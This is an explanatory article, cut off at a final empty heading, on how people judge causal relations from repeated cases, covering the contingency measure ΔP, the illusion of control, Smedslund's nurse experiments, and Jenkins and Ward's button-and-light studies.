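# Illusion of control and other systematic errors in human causal learning

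## How a causal relation is judged from repeated cases

Causal learning is the process by which people come to believe that one kind of event causes another, for example that a food gives them a rash or that a medicine shortens a cold. People do not observe causation directly but infer it from cues. In *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*, Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023) take the main cues from the philosopher David Hume: a cause comes before its effect, the two are close together in time and space, and the effect becomes more or less frequent when the cause is present. Psychologists have studied the last cue since the 1960s, mostly by giving people a series of cases and asking how strongly one event influences the other. People are fairly good at this task, but they make systematic errors. They credit useless treatments, overestimate their own influence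 on chance events (the illusion of control), and find associations between traits or symptoms that are not in the records (illusory correlation).

### Four kinds of case

A patient with a headache takes a pill, and an hour later the headache is gone. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, summarize the patient's reasoning as "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." They think the same reasoning sustains belief in homeopathy, which 34% of Europeans consider effective, although studies find no benefit beyond a placebo effect.

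Most headaches end by themselves, so a patient who recovers after taking a pill does not know whether the headache would have ended without it. The patient cannot tell even from a hundred recoveries if every one of them followed a pill. To judge the pill, the patient also needs to know how often people take it and stay ill, how often they recover without it, and how often they stay ill without it.

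Researchers arrange these possibilities in a table with four cells. The *putative cause* is the event whose effect is being judged, here taking the pill. The *outcome* is the event it might produce, here recovery. Each letter stands for the number of cases in its cell.

| | Outcome occurs (recovery) | Outcome does not occur (still ill) |
|---|---|---|
| **Putative cause present (pill)** | a | b |
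| **Putative cause absent (no pill)** | c | d |

The patient who credits the pill has looked only at cell a. The usual way to use all four cells is to work out the outcome's rate in each row and subtract one from the other. The result is the *contingency*, written ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

ΔP is the share of treated people who recover minus the share of untreated people who recover. The second share is the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs when the possible cause is absent. ΔP runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when the outcome is more frequent with the cause than without it, and negative when the outcome is less frequent, as it would be with a pill that slowed recovery.

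Suppose that 100 people take a pill and 80 recover, and that another 100 people do not take it and 80 of them also recover. The difference between the two recovery rates, ΔP, is 80/100 − 80/100 = 0. This is a *null contingency*, meaning that the outcome is equally frequent with and without the putative cause. Yet 80 people can truthfully report that they took the pill and got well. If 1,000 people took it and recovered at the same rate, there would be 800 such reports, and ΔP would still be zero. The number of these coincidences depends on how many people take the pill and how many get well anyway, so it can be large even when the pill does nothing.

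If 50 of the 100 untreated people recover instead, ΔP becomes 80/100 − 50/100 = 0.3, which is some reason to think that the pill helps. The treated group is the same as before, with 80 well and 20 ill, so someone who looked only at people who had taken the pill could not tell the useful pill from the worthless one. If 95 of the untreated people had recovered, ΔP would have been −0.15, a hint that the pill does harm.

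A *causal illusion* is the judgment that one event causes another when their contingency is zero. When the supposed cause is the person's own action, researchers usually call this an illusion of control.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on the contingency judgment task, which begins with a cover story. In *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, for example, participants imagine that they are doctors in a research laboratory who must find out whether a medicine called Batatrim heals the crises of a dangerous illness called Lindsay Syndrome. Both the medicine and the illness are fictitious. The medicine is invented so that participants' beliefs about real drugs do not influence their judgments, and other versions use invented vitamins and chemicals for the same reason. Experimenters have also used foods and allergic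 reactions, or fertilizers and plants.

The participant then sees the cases one at a time, usually as patient records on a screen. Each record shows whether the patient took the drug and whether the patient recovered. The four kinds of case appear in random order. Matute and colleagues report that participants usually see between 20 and 100 cases, with 40 to 50 as the norm. At the end, the participant rates how effective the drug is, typically from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally). Some experimenters use a scale from −100 to +100 so that participants can also report that the drug makes things worse. If the contingency in the records was null, the correct rating is zero or close to it, and the researcher interprets a clearly higher rating as a causal illusion.

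The task has two main versions. In the *passive task*, participants only observe, and the experimenter fixes the number of cases in each cell in advance. For example, 25 patients might receive the drug and 25 might not, with 20 recovering in each group, so the recovery rate is 0.8 with or without the drug. In the *active task*, participants decide when the cause occurs. They choose whether to give each new patient the drug, then see whether the patient recovers. If the contingency is meant to be null, the probability of recovery is the same either way.

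The active task is more like treating one's own headaches, but the experimenter loses some control over the evidence. A participant who wants to cure everyone may treat 45 patients out of 50. The base rate must then be learned from five untreated patients, and one more or one fewer recovery among them changes it by 0.2. So the contingency a participant experiences can differ from the one in the program. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that the average experienced contingency stayed close to zero, but the calculation had to omit anyone who had treated every patient or none, because one of the two rates then has no cases. Some experimenters ask participants to act on about half of the trials. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues note that judgments are then less biased than when people simply try to produce the outcome, which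 suggests that part of the error comes from the evidence people gather for themselves.

### How well people usually do

On the whole, people judge causal relations from repeated cases reasonably well, which makes their systematic errors more interesting. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, say that people learn causes remarkably well given how hard the task is, and older experiments on contingency provide some quantitative support for that view.

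Wasserman and Shaklee (1984), in *Judging response-outcome relations*, told students that Kim's new radio buzzes now and then and that Kim taps a wire inside it to see whether this makes a difference. Each problem sheet showed a time line of 24 intervals, with taps in 12 of them, and when the radio buzzed. The 24 problems had contingencies from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.25, and the overall frequency of buzzing varied separately. In the main part of the first experiment, 552 students each judged one problem on a scale from −4 (tapping prevents the sound) to +4 (tapping causes it).

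ΔP accounted for 86.47% of the variance in ratings between the problems, and the overall frequency of the buzz for only 3.21%. The four problems with a null contingency had average ratings between −0.13 and +0.09. But students used far too little of the scale. When the buzz came after every tap and never otherwise, the average rating was 2.30 instead of 4, and in the opposite case, where tapping always prevented the buzz, it was only −1.43.

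These are averages over about 23 students per problem. Individual ratings of the same problem commonly differed by a couple of points, so the typical student was a worse judge than the group. In a second experiment, 34 students judged all 24 problems twice, once from time lines and once from tables that listed the four counts. With the tables, their ratings again followed ΔP closely (it accounted for 81.35% of the variance, against 12.58% for the frequency of the buzz). With the time lines, the frequency of the buzz accounted for more of the variance than ΔP did, 51.79% against 39.48%. People make decent use of the four counts when they have them, but they are more easily swayed by how often the outcome happens when they must pick the cases out of a stream of events, as they mostly must in everyday life.

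Shanks and Dickinson (1991), in *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, had 12 people choose when to press a space bar over two-minute periods and watch whether a triangle on the screen lit up. In any second with a press, the triangle lit up with probability 0.875. In a second without one, the probability was 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875, depending on the problem, so pressing made a large difference, a moderate one or none. The contingencies people actually experienced were 0.725, 0.386 and −0.019, and their ratings of the space bar's effect, from 0 to 100, fell in the same order. Another 16 people gave no ratings but earned three points for each flash and lost one for each press. They pressed less when pressing had less effect, so both behaviour and ratings were sensitive to contingency.

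A fourth problem had a null contingency with rare flashes. Ratings for it did not differ reliably from those for the null contingency with frequent flashes, but with only 12 judges this is weak evidence that frequency had no influence. Ratings tended to be higher when flashes were frequent, consistent with several other studies Shanks and Dickinson knew of.

*Rating Causal Relations* (Wasserman, Elek and colleagues, 1993) reports similar results from three later experiments, in which 150 students tapped a telegraph key and watched a lamp. Their causal ratings closely approximated ΔP. The students also estimated the two probabilities whose difference is ΔP, the chance of the light with a tap and without one. The errors in those estimates did not match the errors in the causal ratings, so the students probably did not arrive at their ratings by estimating the two probabilities and subtracting.

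Laboratory tasks like these take minutes and leave participants nothing else to attend to, whereas a person trying out a medicine may need weeks to judge it. Willett and Rottman, in *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over Long Timeframes*, therefore sent participants one case a day on their smartphones for 24 days, and had the same people judge other sets of 24 cases in rapid succession. The final analysis covered 413 participants. Two of the sets had a real contingency, of +0.5 or −0.5, and another two had none, although the outcome was common in both. Rottman (2025), summarizing that work in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, reports that at either pace people learned the real relations accurately but also believed in relations that were absent from the null sets. Because the illusion appeared at both paces and alongside accurate learning, it is hard to attribute to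 inattention or to the haste of laboratory tasks.

### Contingency, causation and the choice of yardstick

A positive contingency is evidence for a cause, but it can mislead even someone who calculates it correctly. In the example, 80 of 100 treated and 50 of 100 untreated patients recovered. Suppose that the pill does nothing, and that 90% of patients with a mild form of the illness recover, compared with 40% of those with a severe form. If patients with the mild form were more likely to take the pill, the treated group might have 80 mild cases (72 recoveries) and 20 severe ones (8 recoveries), and the untreated group 20 mild cases (18 recoveries) and 80 severe ones (32 recoveries). The totals are still 80 and 50, so ΔP is 0.3, but the whole difference is due to the severity of the illness.

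One remedy is to calculate ΔP separately for the mild and the severe cases, where it is zero both times. In extreme examples, called Simpson's paradox, the relation reverses sign once the third factor is held constant. When Rottman gave participants two possible causes to learn about, they allowed for one when judging the other, over weeks as well as minutes, though less fully than they should have. They also tended to rate a weak cause lower when a stronger one was present. The cover story in the simple one-drug task contains no third factor, so the experimenter can use ΔP as the measure of what participants should conclude.

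Researchers disagree about whether people should judge causal strength by ΔP. Cheng (1997) treats ΔP as a measure of how two events vary together, but holds that people are trying to estimate the cause's *causal power*, the probability that it produces the outcome when nothing else has already done so. Other researchers prefer a Bayesian standard, which concerns how strongly the cases support the existence of any link at all. *Models of covariation-based causal judgment* (2007), a large meta-analysis, found that the rule that best fitted people's actual judgments was the amount of confirming evidence minus the amount of disconfirming evidence, which differs from ΔP.

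The choice between ΔP and causal power matters more for some data sets than for others. For Willett and Rottman's set with a ΔP of 0.5, causal power is 0.67, so a rating of 60 out of 100 would be too high by ΔP and too low by causal power. For their two null sets, both measures are zero. Experimenters who want to study an error that doesn't depend on the choice of measure therefore have good reason to use null contingencies.

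## Nurses judging a symptom and a disease: counting only the cases that fit

A group's ratings can follow ΔP closely even when nobody calculates it. Someone who looked at only two or three of the four cells would often reach much the same answer. To find out how people judge a relation, psychologists therefore need sets of cases in which using only part of the table gives the wrong answer. Jan Smedslund was among the first to study this. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who researched how children's thinking develops, had asked at what age a child can tell whether two traits, such as blue eyes and light hair, go together. They put it at 14 or 15 at the earliest, because the child has to compare all four combinations. Smedslund (1963) gave the same kind of problem to adults.

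### A hundred patient cards

Karl Halvor Teigen describes the study in a chapter of *Respect for Thought* (2020), edited by Lindstad, Stänicke and Valsiner. In both experiments, student nurses looked through a pack of 100 cards, one for each patient. Letters on each card stood for the patient's symptoms and diagnoses. The nurses had to judge whether symptom A was connected with disease F. The symptom takes the place of the possible cause in the table, although nobody supposed that it caused the disease. Cell a holds the patients with both, b those with only the symptom, c those with only the disease, and d those with neither.

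In the first experiment Smedslund used five different packs. One group, 19 students in Oslo, saw a pack with 25 patients in each cell, so the symptom did not help predict the disease. Three of them called the relation strong, ten called it medium, and one said there was none. Asked for their reasons, more than half pointed to the number of patients who had both A and F. Many others seemed to think that a relation existed whenever a card showed both letters and was absent otherwise. Nobody showed that they understood that all four cells matter.

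The students had found the first task abstract and tiring, so Smedslund made the second as easy as possible. Each card now showed only whether a patient had the symptom and whether they had the disease. The 28 students could rearrange the cards and take notes. The cards described 37 patients with both, 17 with only the symptom, 33 with only the disease and 13 with neither. Twenty-four students concluded that symptom and disease were related, two saw no relation and two gave up. Those who saw a relation typically explained that the pile with both was the largest, or was large. Only five students sorted the cards into four groups, and nobody used the pencil and paper.

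The disease was slightly less common among patients with the symptom (37 of 54, or 69%) than among those without it (33 of 46, or 72%). Smedslund concluded that adults without statistical training have no adequate concept of correlation and that, to the extent that they reason statistically, they rely entirely on cases where both events are present (cell a).

### Four rules and how to tell them apart

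Relying on cell a is one of several shortcuts. Psychologists usually distinguish four rules that a person might follow, and these rules can lead to different judgments of the same data. Suppose 8 of 10 patients who take a drug recover, as do 4 of 5 who don't take it (a = 8, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1).

| Rule | What the person compares | In the example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell a alone | whether a is large | 8, the largest cell | the drug works |
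| a against b | recoveries and failures among those who took it | 8 against 2 | the drug works |
| Confirming against disconfirming | a + d against b + c | 9 against 6 | the drug works |
| ΔP | a/(a + b) against c/(c + d) | 0.8 against 0.8 | no difference |

Comparing confirming with disconfirming cases is a fairly sophisticated strategy because it uses all four cells and correctly counts an untreated patient who stays ill as evidence for the drug. If the treated and untreated groups are the same size, or if exactly half of all patients recover, the rule always gives the same direction as ΔP. Its errors arise when the groups are unequal and the recovery rate is not one half. With a null contingency, the surplus of confirming cases is N(2p − 1)(2q − 1), where N is the number of patients, p the share who took the drug and q the share who recovered. In the example this is 15 × 1/3 × 3/5 = 3,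 or 9 − 6. When most patients take the drug and most recover, the surplus is positive, so a worthless drug will look useful by this rule too.

To find out which rule someone uses, researchers can give a set of problems on which the rules disagree and look at which ones the person gets wrong. Four problems are enough to show the principle:

| Problem | a | b | c | d | ΔP | Rules that give the right answer |
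|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | +0.50 | all four |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | +0.50 | all except cell a alone |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | +0.33 | confirming against disconfirming; ΔP |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | only ΔP |

A person who solves problems 1 to 3 and sees a relation in problem 4 is probably weighing confirming against disconfirming cases. But a set of problems can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers to all of them. Shaklee and Tucker had this difficulty in 1980, according to Beyth-Marom's *Perception of correlation reexamined* (1982). In their first experiment, 41% of participants gave answers that fitted both comparing two cells and comparing confirming with disconfirming cases. They chose better problems for a second experiment, in which people read the counts from a table. Of those given the same instructions as before, 23% answered as ΔP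 requires and 25% compared confirming with disconfirming cases. When the question instead spelled out the two conditional probabilities to compare, 42% followed ΔP and nobody relied on cell a alone.

The same reasoning applies to Smedslund's packs. In the second experiment, cell a was the largest and more than twice as large as b, so the students' answers fit either of the two simplest rules. Confirming and disconfirming cases were tied at 50 each, so a person who weighed them equally would have found no relation. The Oslo pack is more informative. With 25 patients in every cell, three of the four rules give the answer "no relation", and only someone who judged by the number of patients with both letters should have found one. Thirteen of the 19 students called the relation medium or strong.

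Even so, "relied entirely on cell a" was too strong. In 1998 the psychologists Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy repeated Smedslund's first experiment with a better design, in which the same people judged all five sets of patients on a scale from −100 to +100. Some sets had the same number of patients in cell a but different contingencies, and people told these sets apart. They rated the positive relation as clearly positive, the negative one as negative, and the three null sets in between. But they tended to see a relation in the null sets, and more so when the disease was common. As Teigen notes, they also recalled the number of patients in each cell fairly well, except that they underestimated how many had neither symptom nor disease. Smedslund's participants had remembered the numbers well too, so their mistake was in how they used them.

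### Why some cells count for more

A weaker claim than Smedslund's, that people use all four cells but not equally, fits both his results and the replication. In 1982 Jennifer Crocker asked people which information they would need to judge accurately whether two things were related. Of them, 77% chose cell a, 60% and 40% chose the two mixed cells, and only 26% chose cell d. In a 1998 review, David Mandel and Darrin Lehman thought it perhaps the most consistent finding in the field that people weight the cells in the order a, b, c, d. This unequal weighting is enough to explain the nurses' judgments, even if they ignored no cell. If Crocker's percentages are used as rough weights, the 50–50 tie in Smedslund's second pack becomes a clear surplus in favour of a relation.

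Part of the imbalance may come from the wording of the task. In his first experiment, Smedslund asked the nurses whether A was "a symptom one should pay attention to" when deciding whether a patient was likely to have F. Beyth-Marom objected that this wording directs people to the patients who have both A and F, and that people in these experiments mostly follow the instructions. The objection is weaker against the second experiment, where Smedslund asked simply whether there was a relationship or connection between the two, though an ordinary listener may understand that question differently from a statistician.

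Beyth-Marom told 273 volunteers that researchers had found "a strong relationship" between two things in a species of animal. Without seeing any data, the volunteers chose which of five statements came closest to what this meant. When the two things were a symptom and a disease, each present or absent, about a third chose a narrow reading, such as that many animals had both. When they were skin colour (light or dark) and the temperature of the animal's territory (high or low), fewer than 6% did so. The word "absent" seems to lead people to treat those cases as if nothing had happened. With either pair, though, only about one person in eight picked the statement that compares two percentages, and most chose a reading based on the number of confirming cases. So better wording would not have made the nurses judge by ΔP, although it might have led them to consider more of the cards.

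People may also have a reason for discounting cell c in particular, the cases in which the outcome happens without the cause. In *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells in a Causal Illusion Task?*, Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023) had participants judge a medicine with a recovery rate of 75% whether or not patients took it. Participants then explained why some untreated patients had recovered. Many said that the illness had run its natural course, others that these patients had stronger immune systems. They were then asked whether the treated patients had recovered for the same reason. On a scale from −100 to +100, those who answered "mostly for the same reason" gave the medicine average ratings of 13 in one group and 0 in another, while those who mostly credited the medicine gave it 52 and 40.

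Someone who believes that the untreated patients recovered because they were unusually strong has a reason not to compare the treated patients with them, and ΔP, which depends on that comparison, is then a poor measure of the medicine's effect. Lovibond and colleagues suggest that the "illusion" could to this extent be a reasonable inference. However, nothing in the cover story indicated that the two groups of patients differed, so the participants must have assumed the difference themselves. They also gave their explanations after rating the medicine, and those who had already decided that it worked may have looked for an explanation to match.

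### One case at a time, or all in a table

The nurses had to work out the numbers from a pack of cards, which is harder than reading them from a table. William Ward and Herbert Jenkins (1965) tested how much this matters. They had participants judge how much control cloud seeding had over rainfall in various American states, using data on whether clouds were seeded and whether it rained. One group saw the days one by one, another saw only a table of the four totals, and a third saw the days one by one and then the table.

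The people who saw only the table mostly judged in line with ΔP. Those who saw the days one by one based their judgments on the confirming cases, meaning days with seeding and rain and days with neither. People who saw both the days and the table judged much like those who saw only the days. If the only difficulty had been remembering the days, the table should have removed it. Ward and Jenkins argued that people who see the cases in sequence organize them differently from the start, and that seeing a table afterward does not undo this. Their instructions may have contributed to the focus on confirming cases, since they defined complete control as rain whenever you seed and no rain whenever you don't, which describes only those cases. But everyone received this definition, so it can't explain why the groups differed.

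Ward and Jenkins could not fully separate the effect of memory from that of organization, because people who saw the cases one by one had to both remember and organize them. In their buzzing radio problem, Wasserman and Shaklee removed the strain on memory by giving people the whole sequence on paper as a time line. Judgments were still worse than with tables, so organization matters even when memory is not an issue.

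Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, studied the same question using formats that readers of health news might meet. They told 256 people in Spain about a trial of a substance against headaches. Of the 24 patients who took it, 18 recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who did not take it, a rate of 75% in both groups. Some participants saw the patients one at a time, others saw a table of the four numbers, and a third group saw the table with happy and sad faces in place of numbers. The last group saw a *frequency tree*, a diagram that splits the 32 patients into 24 takers and 8 non-takers, and then splits each group into those who recovered and those who did not.

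The correct rating was 0 out of 100. The average ratings were 59 for single cases, 54 for the table of numbers, 45 for the faces and 40 for the tree. The faces and the tree were reliably better than single cases, but the table of numbers was not. The table result fits poorly with Ward and Jenkins and with other older experiments, in which plain tables did help. The averages also combine people who saw that the substance did nothing with people who thought it worked well, a split most visible with the faces and the tree.

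A second study, with 390 people, showed where the split came from. All of them saw a table of numbers, in some versions with coloured rows or with the group totals added. Neither addition helped. But Barreiro and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their rating, and could classify 344 of the answers:

| What people said they had considered | Share | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patients who took the substance | 34% | 72 |
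| Both groups, without comparing recovery rates | 21% | 66 |
| The recovery rates of both groups | 45% | 24 |

The average of 72 is close to 75, the percentage of takers who recovered, so many in the top row may have reported that percentage. Even among people who compared the two rates, only 39% gave the correct rating of exactly zero. Some saw that the rates were equal but still rated the substance highly, apparently because they thought the question was about how many takers recovered. Others distrusted a comparison between such small or unequal groups.

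In the last study, with 251 people in Britain, the tree again led to lower ratings than the table (36 against 50) and led more people to compare recovery rates. Once the analysis accounted for how people had reasoned, the format had no reliable effect of its own, which suggests that the tree helps mainly by making the right comparison easier to see. However, all three studies used the same 32 patients. Kao and Wasserman (1993) found that people detect a null contingency less easily when all four counts differ than when some are equal, so the tree's advantage might be larger or smaller with other numbers.

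### Are the cases that fit worth more?

Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen (2007) defended the habit of giving cell a the most weight. Their Bayesian argument concerns how much each observation should change a person's belief. Most things people wonder about are rare. Few patients have any given disease or any given symptom, so a patient who has both is much stronger evidence of a link than a patient who has neither.

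Suppose that 10% of patients have the symptom and 10% have the disease. Suppose also that the symptom and the disease are either unrelated, or related so that half the patients with the symptom have the disease. The table gives the expected share of patients in each cell.

| Cell | If unrelated | If related | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (both) | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| b (symptom only) | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
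| c (disease only) | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| d (neither) | 81% | 85% | 1.05 |

The ratio is the factor by which one such patient should change the odds that symptom and disease are related. A patient with both multiplies the odds by 5, but a patient with neither barely changes them, because healthy people without the symptom are common whether or not the two are related. About 33 such patients provide as much evidence as one patient with both. Cells b and c fall between these two in strength and count against a relation. This is close to the order in which people weight the cells. The argument also explains the order of b and c if the disease is more common than the symptom, because the symptom without the disease is then more surprising than the disease without the symptom. McKenzie and Mikkelsen also found, as the argument predicts, that people attend more to cell d when both events are common,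 so that their absence is rare.

So it can be reasonable to give cell a more weight than cell d, especially for someone who has seen only a few cases and knows that both events are unusual. This does not justify leaving out cell c, because in the table a case of the disease without the symptom is as strong evidence against the relation as a case of the symptom without the disease. Cell d still matters too, since believing that both events are rare means believing that cell d is very large.

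That belief was false for the nurses' pack, in which 54 of the 100 patients had the symptom and 70 had the disease. If a nurse went on assuming rates of 10%, the 37 patients with both would be far more than expected by chance, and the cards would strongly favour a relation. Now take the true rates and compare no relation with a strong one, in which 90% of patients with the symptom have the disease. Each patient with both multiplies the odds of the strong relation by 1.3, and each patient with neither multiplies them by 1.8. The full pack lowers those odds by a factor of more than a million. The nurses could have read the true rates off the cards, so the rarity argument explains at most why they started with the wrong expectations.

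In the headache trial too, taking the substance and recovering were both common. By McKenzie and Mikkelsen's reasoning, the most informative patients were the only two who had neither taken it nor recovered. Participants who looked only at patients who had taken the substance ignored these two, along with the six who had recovered without it.

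## Two buttons and a light: judging control by success

Smedslund's nurses judged records of other people. People judging the effects of their own actions are better placed, because they can act, hold back or do something else and see what changes. In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, Jenkins and Ward (1965) had participants press one of two buttons on each of 60 trials and see one of two outcomes. Afterwards, participants rated how much control the choice of button had given them.

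The first experiment used 50 college graduates who worked for the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. In each pair, one person worked the buttons while a spectator, who could not see the first person, watched the choices and outcomes on a second display. Jenkins and Ward dropped two pairs in which someone had misunderstood the task, leaving 23.

In ten of these pairs, the active participant received the "score" instruction, which was to make a light reading "score" come on as often as possible. The other light read "no score". A punched paper tape with one channel for each button determined which light came on. When the buttons were meant to make no difference, both channels carried the same sequence, so on each trial the same light came on whichever button the participant pressed.

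The rating scale ran from 0 (no control) to 100 (complete control). The experimenter told participants that complete control meant being able to produce either light on any trial by choosing the right button, and that the correct answer might be zero on some problems.

### Useless buttons that beat working ones

Each participant worked through five problems. Every trial included a press, so ΔP in this task is the difference between the two buttons. The ratings in the table come from the ten active participants who received the score instruction.

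| Problem | Chance of "score" with one button | Chance with the other | ΔP | Average scores in 60 trials | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 48 | 72.5 |
| C | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 40 | 55 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 39 | 55 |

In Problem B the choice of button made no difference, yet participants rated their control higher than in Problems X and Y, where the choice did matter. The contingency in Y was twice as large as in X, but participants scored about equally often in both and gave both the same median rating. They correctly judged that they had no control in Problem C, but they scored only eight times there, so someone judging only by the number of scores would have given the same answer.

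Ten people is a small sample, but the spectators' ratings fell in the same order, with medians of 20, 80, 0, 70 and 70. So the error did not depend on pressing the buttons oneself or on pride in one's own performance. Across all participants and problems, individual ratings correlated at 0.70 with the number of successes (0.72 for active participants and 0.68 for spectators).

Jenkins and Ward also tested whether ratings were related to the contingency each person had experienced. In Problem A, for example, a person who pressed each button 30 times would see the two success rates differ by about 0.1 on average by chance. When Jenkins and Ward held the number of successes constant, the correlation between ratings and experienced contingency averaged only 0.13 and was not reliably above zero in any group.

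In Problem Y, participants chose the better button on about 45 of the 60 trials, compared with the 30 expected by chance. In Problem X, where the contingency was weaker, they showed no reliable preference. So they learned which button was better in Problem Y, but the difference between the buttons had little influence on their ratings.

Judging control by successes differs from the four rules that could explain the nurses' answers. If the two rows of the table stand for the two buttons, a person who counts successes adds cells a and c, the successes with each button, and compares the total with the number of trials. The person ignores the comparison between the rows, which is the only part of the data that bears on control.

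People did not favour one button more when scores were frequent, although Jenkins and Ward had expected them to. They thought that frequent scores would lead people to keep pressing whichever button they tried first, which would produce a surplus of confirming cases even when the buttons did nothing. Problem C also counts against this account. The median rating there was zero, even though "no score" was so common that a person who favoured one button would have had an even larger imbalance between confirming and disconfirming cases than in Problem B.

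### Calling for a circle or a square

The other 13 active participants received the "control" instruction. Their two outcomes were a lighted circle and a lighted square, neither better than the other, and they had to learn to produce each of them at will. Before choosing a button, they pressed a "call" button to show which shape they wanted. The call had no effect on what appeared. Jenkins and Ward hoped that people who had to produce both outcomes would use the two buttons more evenly and so judge control more accurately.

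The ratings changed but did not improve. The medians for A, B, C, X and Y were 30, 50, 55, 40 and 65. The strongest contingency, Y, now had the highest rating, but the weaker one, X, was rated below B and C, in which the buttons did nothing. The rating for Problem C rose from 0 to 55, although the probabilities were the same as before.

The number of successes explains this change too. Under the control instruction, a success is a trial on which the shape that appears is the one the person called for. In Problem C the circle appeared on only 8 of the 60 trials and the square on the other 52. Participants noticed, and called for the square on about 43 trials. A person who does this can expect the following number of successes:

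60 × (0.28 × 0.133 + 0.72 × 0.867) ≈ 40

The first product is the chance of calling for a circle and getting one, and the second is the chance of calling for a square and getting one. Participants averaged 39 successes, whereas calling for each shape equally often would have given 30. They had learned to predict the outcome and then took their correct predictions as a sign of control. Jenkins and Ward suspected that people may not distinguish predicting an outcome from controlling it. For example, a person in a dry climate who commands the sky to stay clear will usually get a clear sky, despite having no control over it.

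### Written records, definitions and worked examples

Half of the 46 people in the first experiment chose to write down what happened on each trial. Their ratings correlated with successes at least as strongly as those of people who relied on memory (0.73 against 0.62). Because people chose whether to keep records, this is not a fair test of whether records help, but forgetting was evidently not the main problem. Training in statistics did not seem to help either. Across all three experiments, 19 of the 102 participants had taken a college statistics course, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

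Another possibility is that people took "control" to mean getting what they wanted. They might then have rated their success while understanding that the buttons did nothing in Problem B. The second experiment tested this with 32 Duke University students, who had to define complete, partial and no control correctly before they began. After each problem, half of them estimated how often they could produce one outcome in another 60 trials, and how often they could produce the other if they tried for that instead. The other half compared their own expected results with those of a player who chose buttons by flipping a coin.

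Jenkins and Ward could calculate a subjective ΔP from either pair of estimates. Someone who expected 50 scores when trying to score, and 50 "no scores" (so only 10 scores) when trying not to, would have a subjective ΔP of 40/60, or 0.67. These values had no reliable relation to the ratings of control. Some people rated their control as almost complete even though their own estimates implied that they could not change the outcome.

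So people did use "control" to mean something other than the ability to alter what happens. But this does not make their judgments accurate, because the estimates did not follow the actual contingency either. Only 18 of the 32 students gave higher values on average for problems with a real contingency than for those without one, when 16 would be expected by chance. The estimates were also very erratic, which suggests the students found the questions hard.

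In the third experiment, 24 students began with two sample problems, and the experimenter told them the correct rating for each in advance. One sample had strong control, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a correct rating of 80. The other had no control. For one group, the two outcomes in the no-control sample were equally frequent, so the students had far fewer successes than with strong control (28 against 43). They could have judged both samples correctly by counting successes. For the other two groups, one outcome in the no-control sample appeared on 90% of trials whatever they pressed, and they had about as many successes without control as with it. The experimenter also told one of these two groups how often a player flipping a coin would have succeeded.

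Students in the first group kept judging by success, with an average correlation of 0.77 between ratings and successes on the five test problems. In the other two groups, the average correlation was only 0.18 and 0.38. These students had learned from the samples that frequent success need not mean control, but they had not learned what to judge by instead. The average correlations between ratings and actual contingency were 0.25, 0.01 and 0.25 in the three groups, none reliably above zero. With eight students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

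Participants might also have credited a *pattern* of presses, such as left, left, right. In the first experiment, the instructions mentioned that patterns might matter, and 40 of the 46 people came to believe that the outcome depended on earlier trials. Someone with this belief has no reason to compare the two buttons. To see whether it was behind the errors, Jenkins and Ward gave the students in the second experiment tables of counts for three imaginary problems, from which nobody could form an idea about patterns. These are the median ratings of students with the score instruction, 12 to 15 of whom chose to answer each problem:

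| ΔP in the table of counts | Scores in 60 trials | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 50 |

The ratings again rose with the number of successes. This is hard to reconcile with the cloud-seeding experiment, in which people judged much better when they saw only a table. But these students had just spent 300 trials pressing buttons and rating their control, and they may well have judged the table by the same habit.

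### Assuming that nothing happens by itself

Jenkins and Ward asked all 102 participants how much control someone has if they make the same response on every trial and always get the same outcome. Forty-nine answered "complete control", 15 "medium control" and 8 "no control". Only 30 chose "uncertain", the one answer the description supports, since the other response was never tried.

"Complete control" would be a sensible answer if the outcome never happened without the response. Jenkins and Ward conjectured that people generally assume this, and so judge their success against a base rate of zero. If c/(c + d) is taken to be zero, ΔP equals a/(a + b), the share of attempts that succeed. A person who makes this assumption in Problem B will arrive at a control of 80%. This is close to what people reported, so their only error may have been the assumed base rate.

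In everyday life the assumption is usually right. Chairs seldom move unless someone pushes them, and a lamp seldom comes on until someone throws the switch. A person who presses a switch and sees the lamp light up does not need to compare a series of cases with and without pressing, because long experience has already supplied the base rate. The assumption fails when the outcome often happens anyway, as a win does in a game of chance or recovery does in a mild illness. (Experiments with fictitious medicines find the same pull towards high ratings when recovery is common, which psychologists call the outcome-density effect.)

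The conjecture came after the results, and the experiments only partly support it. Participants often said they controlled just one of the two lights. This is impossible if control means changing the probabilities, because making "score" more frequent makes "no score" less frequent, but it is a natural thing to say about an event that supposedly would not happen by itself. Jenkins and Ward also noted that almost half of the people with the score instruction claimed some control in Problem C, despite only eight scores in 60 trials. But the average rating was only 0.4 among active participants and 5.3 among spectators, whereas assuming a base rate of zero would imply about 13. In Problem A, with a success rate of 50%, the median was only 20. People seem to have attributed some of their success to luck, though much less than they should have.

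### One button instead of two

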